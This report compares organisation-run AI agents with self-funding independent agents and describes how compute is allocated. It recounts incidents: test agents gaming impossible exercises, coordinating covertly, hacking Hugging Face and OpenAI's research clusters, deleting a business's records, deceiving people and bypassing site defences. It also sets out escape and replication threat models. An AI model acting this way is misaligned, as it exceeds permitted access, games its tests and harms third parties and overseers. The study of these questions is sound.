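# Organisations' AI systems and independent AI agents: trade, competition for computing power, or separation

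## What are the two kinds of AI system, and what resources do they share?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT or Claude, plans steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment service. Companies and public bodies run agents within their own accounts and budgets to answer customers, update records and write software. A much smaller number of developers, many from the cryptocurrency world, are trying to build agents that earn money, rent their own servers and keep running with nobody in charge. If they succeed, both kinds of agent will use the same types of machines and the same internet. They might trade with each other, compete for computing power, or interact very little.

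The word "agent" doesn't distinguish the two kinds of AI system. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, set working criteria instead. A product counted if it could operate with little human oversight, pursue a broad goal by making at least three tool calls on its own, change things on a computer rather than just chat, and handle vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks.

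An agent can be highly autonomous and still belong entirely to a company. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, and grades it by the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who only watches. On six of the 30 products in the index, an incoming email or a database change can start a deployed agent, which then runs without human involvement. Such an agent is highly autonomous but not independent, because the company that deployed it pays for every step and can delete it.

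### What it takes to run an agent

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the long calculation that sets those numbers, and inference is running the finished model to produce output. An agent needs inference at nearly every step because it calls the model each time it decides what to do next. Training and inference both use processing capacity, known as compute, which is mainly time on GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models.

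Most people who run agents don't own the GPUs that run the model. They send text to a model provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which arranges the inference and charges for it. The rest of the agent is a fairly light program that stores memory and calls tools, and it fits on an ordinary rented server. So an agent could copy that program to a new server and still have to buy inference from the same provider.

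Open-weight models avoid this problem. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models, and no provider can withdraw them. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that they lag the best closed models by less than a year.

A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to limit what a program can reach. ChatGPT Agent, for instance, works inside a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, and its command line has limited network access. Staufer and colleagues found documented sandboxing for nine of the 30 products they studied. Some of the others may also use sandboxes, but without documentation.

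### Four tests, and four cases

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design about agents that outlive their owners, describes the ordinary arrangement, in which a human principal funds the agent's wallet, provides its compute, sets its objective and answers for the consequences. This translates fairly directly into four tests: who pays for the agent, who sets its goal, who can switch it off, and whose account it runs in.

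An organisation-deployed system is an AI system that a company or public body runs under its own accounts, budget and permissions, so all four answers lead back to that organisation. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) includes much of this in its definition, which requires an owner, an identity, a cost record and an escalation path.

An independent agent keeps running and choosing its actions without day-to-day direction from an organisation or person. Someone may still have launched it and written its goal. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers only agents of this kind, whose developer sets a top-level objective, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, and then steps away. The useful question for the second test is therefore who can change the goal now.

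It's easy to confuse independent agents with out-of-scope agents, which are an organisation's own agents acting beyond their task or permissions but still running on its resources. The corporate practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) fear agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear human owner to shut them down. That would be a serious failure of oversight, but the company would still be billed for the agents' resources and could cut them off once somebody noticed.

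The table applies the tests to four cases.

| Case | Who pays? | Who sets the goal? | Who can switch it off? | Whose account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's customer-service agent | The company | The company | The company | The company's |
| A hobbyist's always-on assistant | The hobbyist | The hobbyist, often loosely | The hobbyist | The hobbyist's |
| An agent with its own digital wallet | The wallet, which somebody has to fill first | The developer at launch, perhaps nobody since | Whoever controls the server or the model access | The developer's, or one the agent opened |
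| A copied model on rented machines | A backer, the agent's own income, or a theft victim | Whoever made the copy, or nobody now | The cloud company, if it finds the copy | Possibly one under a false name |

The customer-service agent is the clear example of an organisation's AI system, though the organisation may have limited means of stopping it. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products they examined. Four run on their own but have no documented way to stop them, and some business platforms let customers stop all their agents at once but not one at a time.

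A hobbyist's AI assistant does not fit neatly into either group. OpenClaw is the best-known program of this type, and *ASTELD* (2026) rates its design as high as the fourth of five autonomy levels, where an agent breaks down a complex goal and carries it out from start to finish. No organisation runs the assistant, but a person pays for it and can shut it down. It is a personal tool while that person keeps giving it tasks, but if they lose interest and leave their payment card on file, it starts to meet the definition of an independent agent without any change to the software. The agent cannot be relied on to alert its owner, since the agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) fell short of the level at which an agent recognises that a situation exceeds its competence and hands over to a human. Hu and Fangting consider the extreme case, in which the owner dies and payments continue from the agent's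 wallet.

The word "wallet" covers several arrangements. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, includes accounts held by a custodian, payment credentials delegated by a person, and wallets on a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers maintain) that are controlled only by a cryptographic key. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) list the idea that any of these makes an agent autonomous as a misconception. They distinguish "intelligence autonomy", acting on one's own perception and learning, from "execution autonomy", resistance to tampering and shutdown, and argue that a wallet provides neither. A wallet lets the agent pay without waiting for human approval, but whoever runs the server can still turn the server off.

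*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent tied to Solana, a public blockchain. On 2 August 2026 the agent's on-chain rules became permanently unchangeable, even for the person who deployed it. But it still halts if its wallet runs out of funds. Its operator can also halt it by stopping the ordinary computer process that generates its cryptographic proofs or by withholding a signing key, so by the third test it belongs to its operator.

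Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d'un agent IA OpenClaw*, an article on a French cryptocurrency news site, reports a claim made in February 2026 by the developer Roland Bewick. He said his OpenClaw agent had used a bitcoin wallet to rent a server and buy model credits, and had started a second agent with no human intervention. The article also says the second agent works in marketing for Alby, the firm behind the wallet. If so, a company benefits from the second agent's work and presumably directs it, which makes it closer to an organisation's system than to an independent agent, even though its computing was paid for from an agent's bitcoin wallet.

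With a copied model, all four answers can be missing at once. Running one requires published or stolen weights and enough GPU time, but no model provider. The cloud company that rents out the machines may be the only party able to stop it, and that company may know only that the customer pays on time.

### Four levels of independence

The tests classify agents as they are now, while Qu and colleagues describe something closer to a series of levels, with one fewer way to stop an agent at each level.

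At Level 1, the agent can use tools and work through long tasks, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, computing power and means of payment. It can easily be stopped by ending the process or revoking its credentials. Most agents in use today are at this level, including many with wallets.

A Level 2 agent is self-funding, meaning that it controls money and its expected income at least covers its running costs, including model calls and server rent. A sponsor can no longer stop it by cutting the budget. It is otherwise as fragile as before, because it still runs on one particular host or in one account that depends on somebody's identity, and having money doesn't help if the host shuts that down.

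Level 3 adds copying. The agent rents new machines, transfers its keys, memory and instructions to them, and resumes work. The lineage of copies survives as long as new ones appear faster than defenders remove them. Shutting down one server achieves little, so defenders have to find copies across several cloud companies at once or target something the copies share, which could be money. In one arrangement that Qu and colleagues consider, every copy draws on a single wallet that the developer set up, and the developer can cut off their funds by emptying it. Giving each copy its own wallet would prevent this, but it would also end the developer's income, and they expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. For that reason, the earliest copying agents may well have a central weak point.

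At Level 4, the agent adapts. It watches its profits, failures and account bans, proposes changes to its own strategy or code, tests them, adopts them and reverses the ones that go wrong. It can try to work around a new website rule that would have ended a Level 3 agent's income, and no single administrator can end the lineage. The remedies Qu and colleagues suggest all act on the agent's surroundings: freezing or seizing its funds, watching for odd patterns of automated server rental, and requiring proof that a customer is human.

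The first remedy is limited because, as Hu and Fangting also point out, nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the level of the protocol. A freeze has to come from intermediaries. They mention the companies that issue stablecoins (tokens that track the value of an ordinary currency), which can freeze their own coins. Those companies couldn't freeze the funds of an agent that held only bitcoin, though the agent would still have to find sellers who accept bitcoin.

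Qu and colleagues say that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, but they consider one possible in the near term because every component already exists. They concede that agents still make compounding errors over long tasks and often get worse when they modify themselves. Agents also might not reach the levels in order. A copied model that spreads across machines using stolen credentials would have the persistence of Level 3 without earning the income of Level 2. It seems better to treat the levels as properties that an agent can have in different combinations.

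### What both populations need

The first shared resource is chip time, which buyers can get as reserved or spot capacity. Reserved capacity is guaranteed by contract for months or years. Spot capacity is rented by the hour at a changing price, and the seller may withdraw it. A large company can use either, but an independent agent with a small balance and no legal identity will mostly be limited to spot capacity.

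The two kinds of system overlap even more in their model providers. Almost all the products in the index run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and Staufer and colleagues warn that a price change or an outage at one provider would affect many of them at once. Independent agents can depend on the same providers. The developer Sigil Wen claimed to have built the first AI that pays for its own existence. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402* reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected partly because such "sovereign" agents depend on models run by highly centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. An agent that uses an open-weight model avoids that dependence but needs more chip time.

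Both kinds of system also need data, some of it behind paywalls, and web services such as email, payment systems and websites. Websites often can't distinguish company systems from independent agents. Only seven of the 30 indexed products publish stable identifiers that a site can check, and six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. A site that blocks unidentified agents will therefore block many company systems as well as independent agents. The companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes traceable identity among its ten principles for agents. If companies widely adopted traceable identity, sites could admit their agents and block the rest.

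Customers are another shared resource. Independent agents have to sell something, and the obvious candidates are code, text, research summaries and trading decisions, which organisations' systems also produce.

### Interaction, competition and separation

Interaction means that the two sides deal with each other by buying, selling, hiring or negotiating. For example, a retailer's purchasing system might pay an independent agent for translated product descriptions. Competition means that both try to get something that only one of them can use, such as the same hour on the same GPU. Separation means that they neither deal with each other nor draw noticeably on the same limited resources. A hospital's records system might run on the hospital's own hardware, for instance, while an independent agent runs an open-weight model in a rented data centre abroad.

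Trade, competition and separation can overlap between the same two parties. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of two personal assistants that both try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date through a third agent. They compete for the room, then trade, with one paying the other to give way. The paper also uses "permeability" for the degree to which events in a market of AI agents and events in the human economy can affect each other.

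Separation is often only partial. Businesses use HubSpot's Breeze to build their own workflow agents. These agents act mainly on a company's internal databases, which Staufer and colleagues describe as a "natural sandbox" that limits their effect on the outside world. A Breeze agent might never interact with an independent agent. But Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models, so it shares a supplier with any independent agent that buys inference from OpenAI, and a chip shortage at OpenAI may affect both.

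The two kinds of system can compete for computing power without any contact. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 GPUs to rent by the hour, and a bank's system takes 950 of them for an overnight job. An independent agent that needs 100 finds only 50 available. It can wait, pay more elsewhere or do less work, and it has no way of knowing that a bank was involved. If the bank had reserved those 950 GPUs a year earlier, the agent would have faced the same shortage every night.

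## Are AI agents already operating outside the organisations that made or run them?

AI agents have already broken into other companies' systems, left messages for each other on strangers' websites and worked for days on tasks their operators didn't know about. But in nearly all the cases that investigators have traced, an organisation was still paying for the computing. An agent exceeding its permissions looks much like one with no owner from the outside, so the most useful question about each case is who paid for the computing.

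### OpenClaw and the agents with wallets

The most visible agents with no company behind them are the OpenClaw assistants that people set up for themselves. OpenClaw is open-source software that was called Clawdbot and Moltbot in early 2026. According to CGTN's *China cloud platforms integrate AI agent Moltbot* (2026), it runs round the clock on the user's own computer or server, and the user instructs it by chat to manage files, process email and write code.

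Cloud companies want the people who run these agents as customers. Tencent Cloud and Alibaba Cloud launched simplified ways to install the program on 28 January 2026, and by March Tencent and ByteDance were offering free installation and tutorials. Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Offer Free OpenClaw Installations to Boost Cloud Services* (2026) attributes the free offers to competition for cloud business. Large companies therefore already sell computing power for agents they don't direct, although the customer is a person.

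That person's bill depends heavily on the model. Caixin (2026) reported that two OpenClaw tasks cost about 1 yuan (14 US cents) on a Chinese model and $9 on an overseas one, particularly at busy times such as the Lunar New Year. At 20 tasks a day, that is roughly $42 or $2,700 a month. Most owners would quickly notice the larger bill, but some might forget the smaller one, so cheap models make an agent more likely to keep running after its owner has lost interest.

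There is only weak evidence for what should be the clearest cases of independence, agents that are given a wallet and told to support themselves. Roland Bewick and Sigil Wen have described such agents, but both are developers making claims about their own work, and neither account establishes how much an agent earned or how long it lasted without help. Checking this would require the agent's income, its running costs, and a record of how often somebody topped up the wallet or repaired a fault. A public blockchain can show payments reaching a wallet, but not whether they came from a real customer or from the developer using another address.

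People are also still involved, since the second agent in Bewick's account reportedly works for a company and the Solana agent's operator can still stop it. The projects are reasonable evidence that an agent can make payments, but much weaker evidence that one has covered its own costs for long.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of agents escaping their limits began in July 2026, when OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone in its own sandbox. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

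Some of ExploitGym's exercises were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, and found they could leave each other messages in an internal store of software packages that they all used. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

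The agents were fairly well organised. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. The agents developed conventions for claiming and pausing work on shared tools, although these sometimes failed and led to conflict. Some agents that had nearly used up their budgets agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own task, because the results would help the other agents.

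On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. By the afternoon of 11 July the great majority of the agents active there had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the workers that handle datasets in Hugging Face's live service, gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, according to its timeline, which the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

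Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked, since many of the agents already believed that their tasks were impossible. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set. Dubach, a blogger who analysed the incident, points out that people chose the goal, tools, computing power and permissions, even though nobody approved each step.

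OpenAI found evidence connecting the attack to its own agents only on 20 July. On 27 June, before the attack, a security tool had flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On 16 July Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

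The language models that chose the agents' commands ran on OpenAI's infrastructure throughout, at OpenAI's expense. The agents used other people's machines only to carry out those commands. They ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and in a sandbox that somebody else had rented from Modal, a cloud computing company, and they stored files in a stranger's account at another service.

This left the agents dependent on OpenAI's test runs. Early on 12 July a large share of the runs ended at once, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and the attack lost all the coordinators the investigators had identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, although a lack of useful findings also contributed. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and inference for the research model. The agents had access to other companies' machines but couldn't use them to replace that inference.

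Running so many agents is also expensive. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in free model credits from OpenAI, mostly to have other AI agents read and classify the records. An independent agent would need a very large income to buy computing on that scale.

Some of what the agents did outlasted them. OpenAI's agents had first left notes for each other during training in May. The agents that built a new message board in July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use, so they may have learned the habit there. The July agents also left behind keys and code that agents in a later test found and used. Any such carry-over from one group of agents to the next depended on OpenAI continuing to run new ones.

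### Did agents take over a large part of OpenAI's computing power?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made a much stronger claim about the incident. He told a conference in November that OpenAI had "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure", Hindustan Times reported. According to Russell, the agents escaped, broke into Hugging Face, then came back and took over a large part of OpenAI.

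The published record supports part of this. From 26 June agents had administrator control of the internal software store, and on 4 July they used it so heavily that it became unavailable. On 19 July agents took full control of a machine in OpenAI's research environment and moved on to connected systems. In a separate test that day, agents gained administrator rights over a cluster in the cloud service that OpenAI uses to manage research workloads. They also obtained credentials for other internal services and changed network settings in a way that may have exposed some of the research environment to internet traffic.

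OpenAI treated this as a serious breach. Its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, wiped the affected machines and began rebuilding the cluster, a database and the storage systems. Given the extent of this work, "loss of control" does not seem an exaggeration.

Russell's description of the scale is harder to support. The systems that OpenAI lists belonged to its research environment, and it reports no effect on customer data or on how its products worked. In its account of the activity against its own infrastructure, OpenAI doesn't say what share of computing power was involved. With administrator rights over a cluster, the agents could have interfered with work on its machines, but OpenAI doesn't describe them diverting chips to projects of their own. The ROME agent, built by researchers working with Alibaba, reportedly did divert chips when it tried to mine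 cryptocurrency.

The sequence of events also differs from the one Russell gave. OpenAI describes the activity against its own systems as separate from the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and some of that activity began on 9 July, before agents got into Hugging Face's servers. The agents that gained control of the cluster ran on a different unreleased model. They used keys that the earlier agents had left behind, so there was a connection, but the same agents did not leave and return.

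This comparison relies mostly on OpenAI's account, and OpenAI has an interest in making the damage sound limited. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but the breach of OpenAI's systems was outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' investigation. Current evidence indicates that agents gained extensive control over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, but it doesn't support the claim that they took over a large part of its computing power.

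### The fleet on Tencent Cloud

A less harmful case showed how hard it can be to tell from outside who is running a group of agents. Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, agents repeatedly tried to get data, such as which entrance most visitors to a zoo use, from Amap, a Chinese navigation service owned by Alibaba. The Swarmchasers, researchers who had met at an AI hackathon, recorded 2,818 attempts according to The Indian Express, and more than 2,600 according to other reports.

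Most of the attempts failed. TechRadar's *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior* (2026) describes a sample of 2,372 records in which nearly half ended at an empty map page or a login prompt and almost a quarter at a blank tab. A few returned data, such as the share of Amap users heading for Chengdu Zoo who arrived at the north gate (71%).

The agents relied on outside services, so those services bore some of the cost. They used a free security scanner called urlquery.net as a remote browser, and on 4 October alone it handled 1,810 of their requests. They also used a translation tool and a service that stores copies of web pages. In one case they found an access key that another company had exposed in its public source code, and used it to get real map data. The researchers couldn't tell whose account paid for those requests.

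For more than a week, no outsider could say for certain who was responsible. The Swarmchasers traced 15 of the 16 online inboxes they could inspect to Tencent Cloud, but anyone can rent machines there. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* reports that 211 of the requests carried the label "claude", the name of Anthropic's models, although the researchers' tests pointed to Chinese models.

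The researchers also talked to the agents while they were still running. They added text to their website, invisible to human readers, that offered help with fetching data, and some agents wrote in. TechRadar's *Thanks again for your help!* (2026) reports that one agent confirmed that the answers it received matched its own results and thanked the researchers. Another said it was Claude, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't*. The researchers thought this unlikely and suggested that the agents might have been instructed to use that name. An agent's claim about its identity is therefore poor evidence of who runs it.

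Tencent eventually said that it had been using the agents to evaluate other developers' models, that some of the agents had browsed the web in unintended ways, and that it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. It promised tighter network controls and better monitoring. If this account is right, Tencent was paying to run the agents and could have stopped them, yet they continued for four days after the researchers published their first findings.

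In both the Amap and Hugging Face cases, agents broke the rules because they were trying to finish work an organisation had given them. TechRadar notes that if a test asks for data that only Amap displays, and the agent has no legitimate way past Amap's defences, ignoring them is almost the only way to answer correctly. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents went out of scope when they couldn't complete their tasks as intended. Neither group appears to have been seeking money or somewhere else to run permanently.

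### Other tests, and one criminal's fleet

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four smaller incidents in which it had mistakenly connected models to the internet during cybersecurity tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business with a name similar to that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Anthropic found the first three incidents by having an AI agent search 141,000 transcripts. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the search missed the fourth, which had happened in January and came to light only in August.

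The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had similar trouble in its own tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that the models' attempts to deceive reached real people and included an effort to get malware into an open-source project. Mint's *A user’s guide to the universe of rogue AI bots* describes an agent that found another agent was using its access to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The first agent left a note proposing rules for sharing, which worked until one agent locked the other out. This is a small example of competition between agents, but the institute was running both.

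Other agents left messages on public websites. Notes on a German wiki were already known about, and outside investigators linked OpenAI's agents to notes on ten more sites, including a high-school chemistry teacher's. The agents hadn't hacked the sites, and the notes were closer to spam, but the sites' owners were unknowingly storing messages for a company's AI system.

The security company CloudSEK describes a group of agents that needed little supervision but were still a criminal's tools. They carried out whole intrusions unattended, stealing passwords and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets, and also brought in revenue from cryptocurrency mining. A human operator gave them their tasks through the messaging app Telegram and received everything they stole and earned.

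Later cases add little evidence that AI agents are operating outside organisations. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, although it never ran them. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator had outages the same month, and the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a suggestion that superintelligent AI might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that investigators and the companies found ordinary causes: a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

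### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

Phrases such as "rogue AI" cover very different events. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system, and breaking out means leaving an environment meant to contain the AI. In a full escape, the AI gets away from its operator's control altogether. In insider infiltration, the threat is inside an organisation. On 9 October 2026, Sourbut judged that breaking in and breaking out had already happened, and that full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

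The attack on Hugging Face involved both breaking out and breaking in. Most of the Anthropic incidents were only break-ins, because the tests were connected to the internet by mistake and the agents didn't have to break out. Sourbut's examples of systems exposed to break-ins also include Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. An intrusion there would count as a break-in regardless of who was paying for the intruder's machines. The Amap fleet is harder to classify. The agents stayed in their sandbox and the researchers found no access to private systems, but the agents used another company's key, which comes close to breaking in.

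Full escape is the type that would create an independent agent. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology. In Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), he says an AI system could escape by arranging to run on an outside company's hardware, either by paying for it or without the knowledge of the people paying. OpenAI's agents did part of this in July, when they ran commands on machines that other people had rented. To escape fully, they would also have needed a model they could run outside OpenAI, or another company willing to sell them inference.

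The events of 19 July arguably came closest to insider infiltration, because agents gained administrator rights inside the company running them. Sourbut's judgement about full escape still seems right, because none of the cases disclosed in the following weeks involved an agent that had moved its model to outside machines and kept running.

Some experts describe even the July attack in less dramatic terms. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do and that its security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the incident negligence. They mainly dispute who was to blame and how capable the agents were. The agents could still have acted outside an organisation's control, and lax security or negligence would be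 a fairly ordinary reason why they were able to.

### Were organisations usually paying?

The table lists five cases in which outsiders noticed the activity before they knew who was behind it. These cases are a fairer test than out-of-scope agents alone. Testing this only on out-of-scope agents would be circular, because the term already means an organisation's own agents.

| What outsiders noticed | Who paid to run the models? | Who else provided resources? |
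|---|---|---|
| The intrusion at Hugging Face | OpenAI | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and the holder of a storage account |
| Requests to Amap | Tencent, by its own account | Free web services and the owner of an exposed key |
| Messages on ten small websites | OpenAI | The websites' owners |
| Attempts to get into public data services | OpenAI in some cases, unknown in others | urlquery.net |
| The criminal fleet that CloudSEK studied | Probably its human operator | The victims |

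Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026) reports that a September investigation by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found agents probing for weaknesses in three providers of public data, including the University of New Mexico's digital library, while they carried out routine research tasks. Transluce saw no successful intrusions. It linked part of the activity to agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. The agents behind the rest have no known owner, and could belong to another company, to a hobbyist or, much less probably, to nobody.

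An organisation was paying in three of the five cases and for at least some of the agents in a fourth, while a human criminal was behind the fifth. No agent in any of the five cases paid its own costs. OpenClaw is the obvious exception to the pattern of organisations paying, because its users pay for their own assistants, but those assistants also have owners.

Five cases is a small sample, and agents run by organisations were more likely to be found. The agents at Hugging Face and Amap were noticed because there were so many of them or they made so many requests, and large companies are the ones that can afford to run agents in those numbers. Companies also publish reports when they discover their own agents were responsible. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, its highest rate so far,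 but reports can increase simply because more people are looking.

Investigators would have very little reason to look for an independent agent that paid its bills and broke no rules. A forgotten OpenClaw assistant running on a cheap model for $42 a month might leave no trace except a charge on its owner's card statement.

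## How is computing power divided among those who want it?

Buyers usually secure GPU time long before they use it. A few large companies own most AI chips, AI developers reserve capacity on them years ahead, and only what is left goes to customers who rent on demand. A forgotten assistant that costs $42 a month has less direct access, since it buys inference from a model provider, which may rent its chips from a cloud company. A shortage affects each of these buyers differently.

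### Owned clusters

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds about a quarter of the capacity sold since 2022, mostly in chips it designs itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. Epoch AI bases these estimates on company disclosures, analysts' figures and press reports. According to its *AI Chip Owners*, the estimates exclude chips smuggled into China, and a significant minority of the total belongs to owners outside the main categories.

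A company that owns chips can put its own work first. Google divides its chips among Google DeepMind (its AI laboratory), other products such as search, and cloud customers, but it doesn't publish the split. SpaceX, which acquired the AI developer xAI, also divides its computing power. Its share prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), describes training the Grok 5 model at its Colossus II data centre while giving other companies access to some of its capacity.

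An unknown buyer can enter at this stage only by buying chips. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that Nvidia lists one of its workstation GPUs at $16,000, nearly double its launch price in March 2025. An AI agent would also need somebody to install the card, power it and connect it to the internet, and that person could unplug it.

The largest users of chips often don't own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic 1.2 million, though both own very little of that hardware. (The H100 is an Nvidia GPU from 2022 that analysts use as a standard unit.) The estimates are rough, with a range of about 0.8 to 1.7 million for Anthropic.

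### Reserved capacity

Companies that need many chips but don't own them rent them under contract. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a study of the rental market in early 2026, groups these contracts by length. AI laboratories dominate the four- to five-year contracts, which often cover 24,000 or more of Nvidia's newest chips. Smaller AI companies mostly sign for one to three years. Rentals of less than three months are in many cases just leftover capacity, and contracts make up most of the market by value.

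In a shortage, customers who already hold contracts get computing power first, and they often renew when those contracts end. SemiAnalysis found that AI laboratories were renewing their leases on older chips, which kept those chips from returning to the market. Buyers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September 2026. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out. SemiAnalysis helps arrange such rentals and sells price data, so it has some incentive to make the shortage sound severe, but other companies' price indexes also rose.

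Belt and Thomas (2026), in *Is AI Computing Power Becoming a Commodity?*, report that customers commit to roughly 92% of new data-centre capacity before it is built. That figure covers only new capacity, not all GPU-hours. Many reserved hours go unused. Belt and Thomas cite data showing that some companies use as little as 5% of the GPU clusters they rent or own. Outsiders can't easily use the idle hours because there is very little resale, although SemiAnalysis has heard of tenants subletting parts of their clusters.

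A new customer can try to negotiate a contract, but sellers can now choose between buyers and ask for more money in advance. They like long contracts with large customers partly because lenders see a signed contract with a reliable company as good security for a loan, which a contract with an independent agent would not be.

One customer can take a whole data centre. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1, more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported two weeks later that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and that either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice. By June the deal covered about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and Colossus II. The monthly fee works out at roughly $5.30 per GPU-hour if every chip runs all month, though the chips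 vary in power.

The deal has since grown. *Anthropic and SpaceX*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), compared the two companies' filings and found that by October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, probably in December. Neither side can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. After that, either can again leave with 90 days' notice.

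Even a very large contract could release hundreds of thousands of GPUs in the first half of 2027. Small buyers would probably get few of them. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that if Anthropic left, it could easily move the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models.

Some of Anthropic's other commitments are much firmer. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity.

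### Renting by the hour

Short-term capacity is sold mainly as on-demand or spot machines. An on-demand machine has a fixed hourly price, and the customer can normally keep it for as long as they pay. A spot machine is usually cheaper, but the provider can take it back.

On-demand prices rarely change. According to SemiAnalysis, sellers watch how many of their machines are in use and adjust the price only if that number stays low or reaches the maximum. In a shortage, customers therefore tend to see a "sold out" notice before prices rise. Customers who already have machines do best, and in early 2026 they kept them even after sellers had raised prices, presumably because they doubted they could get them back.

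Spot customers are the first to lose their machines when the seller needs the capacity for somebody else. Amazon's cloud normally gives two minutes' notice, which is long enough for an agent to save its memory elsewhere but not to finish a long task. The low price isn't guaranteed either. SemiAnalysis reports that in early 2026, customers on Amazon's spot market were competing to pay $14 an hour for each B200, a newer Nvidia chip.

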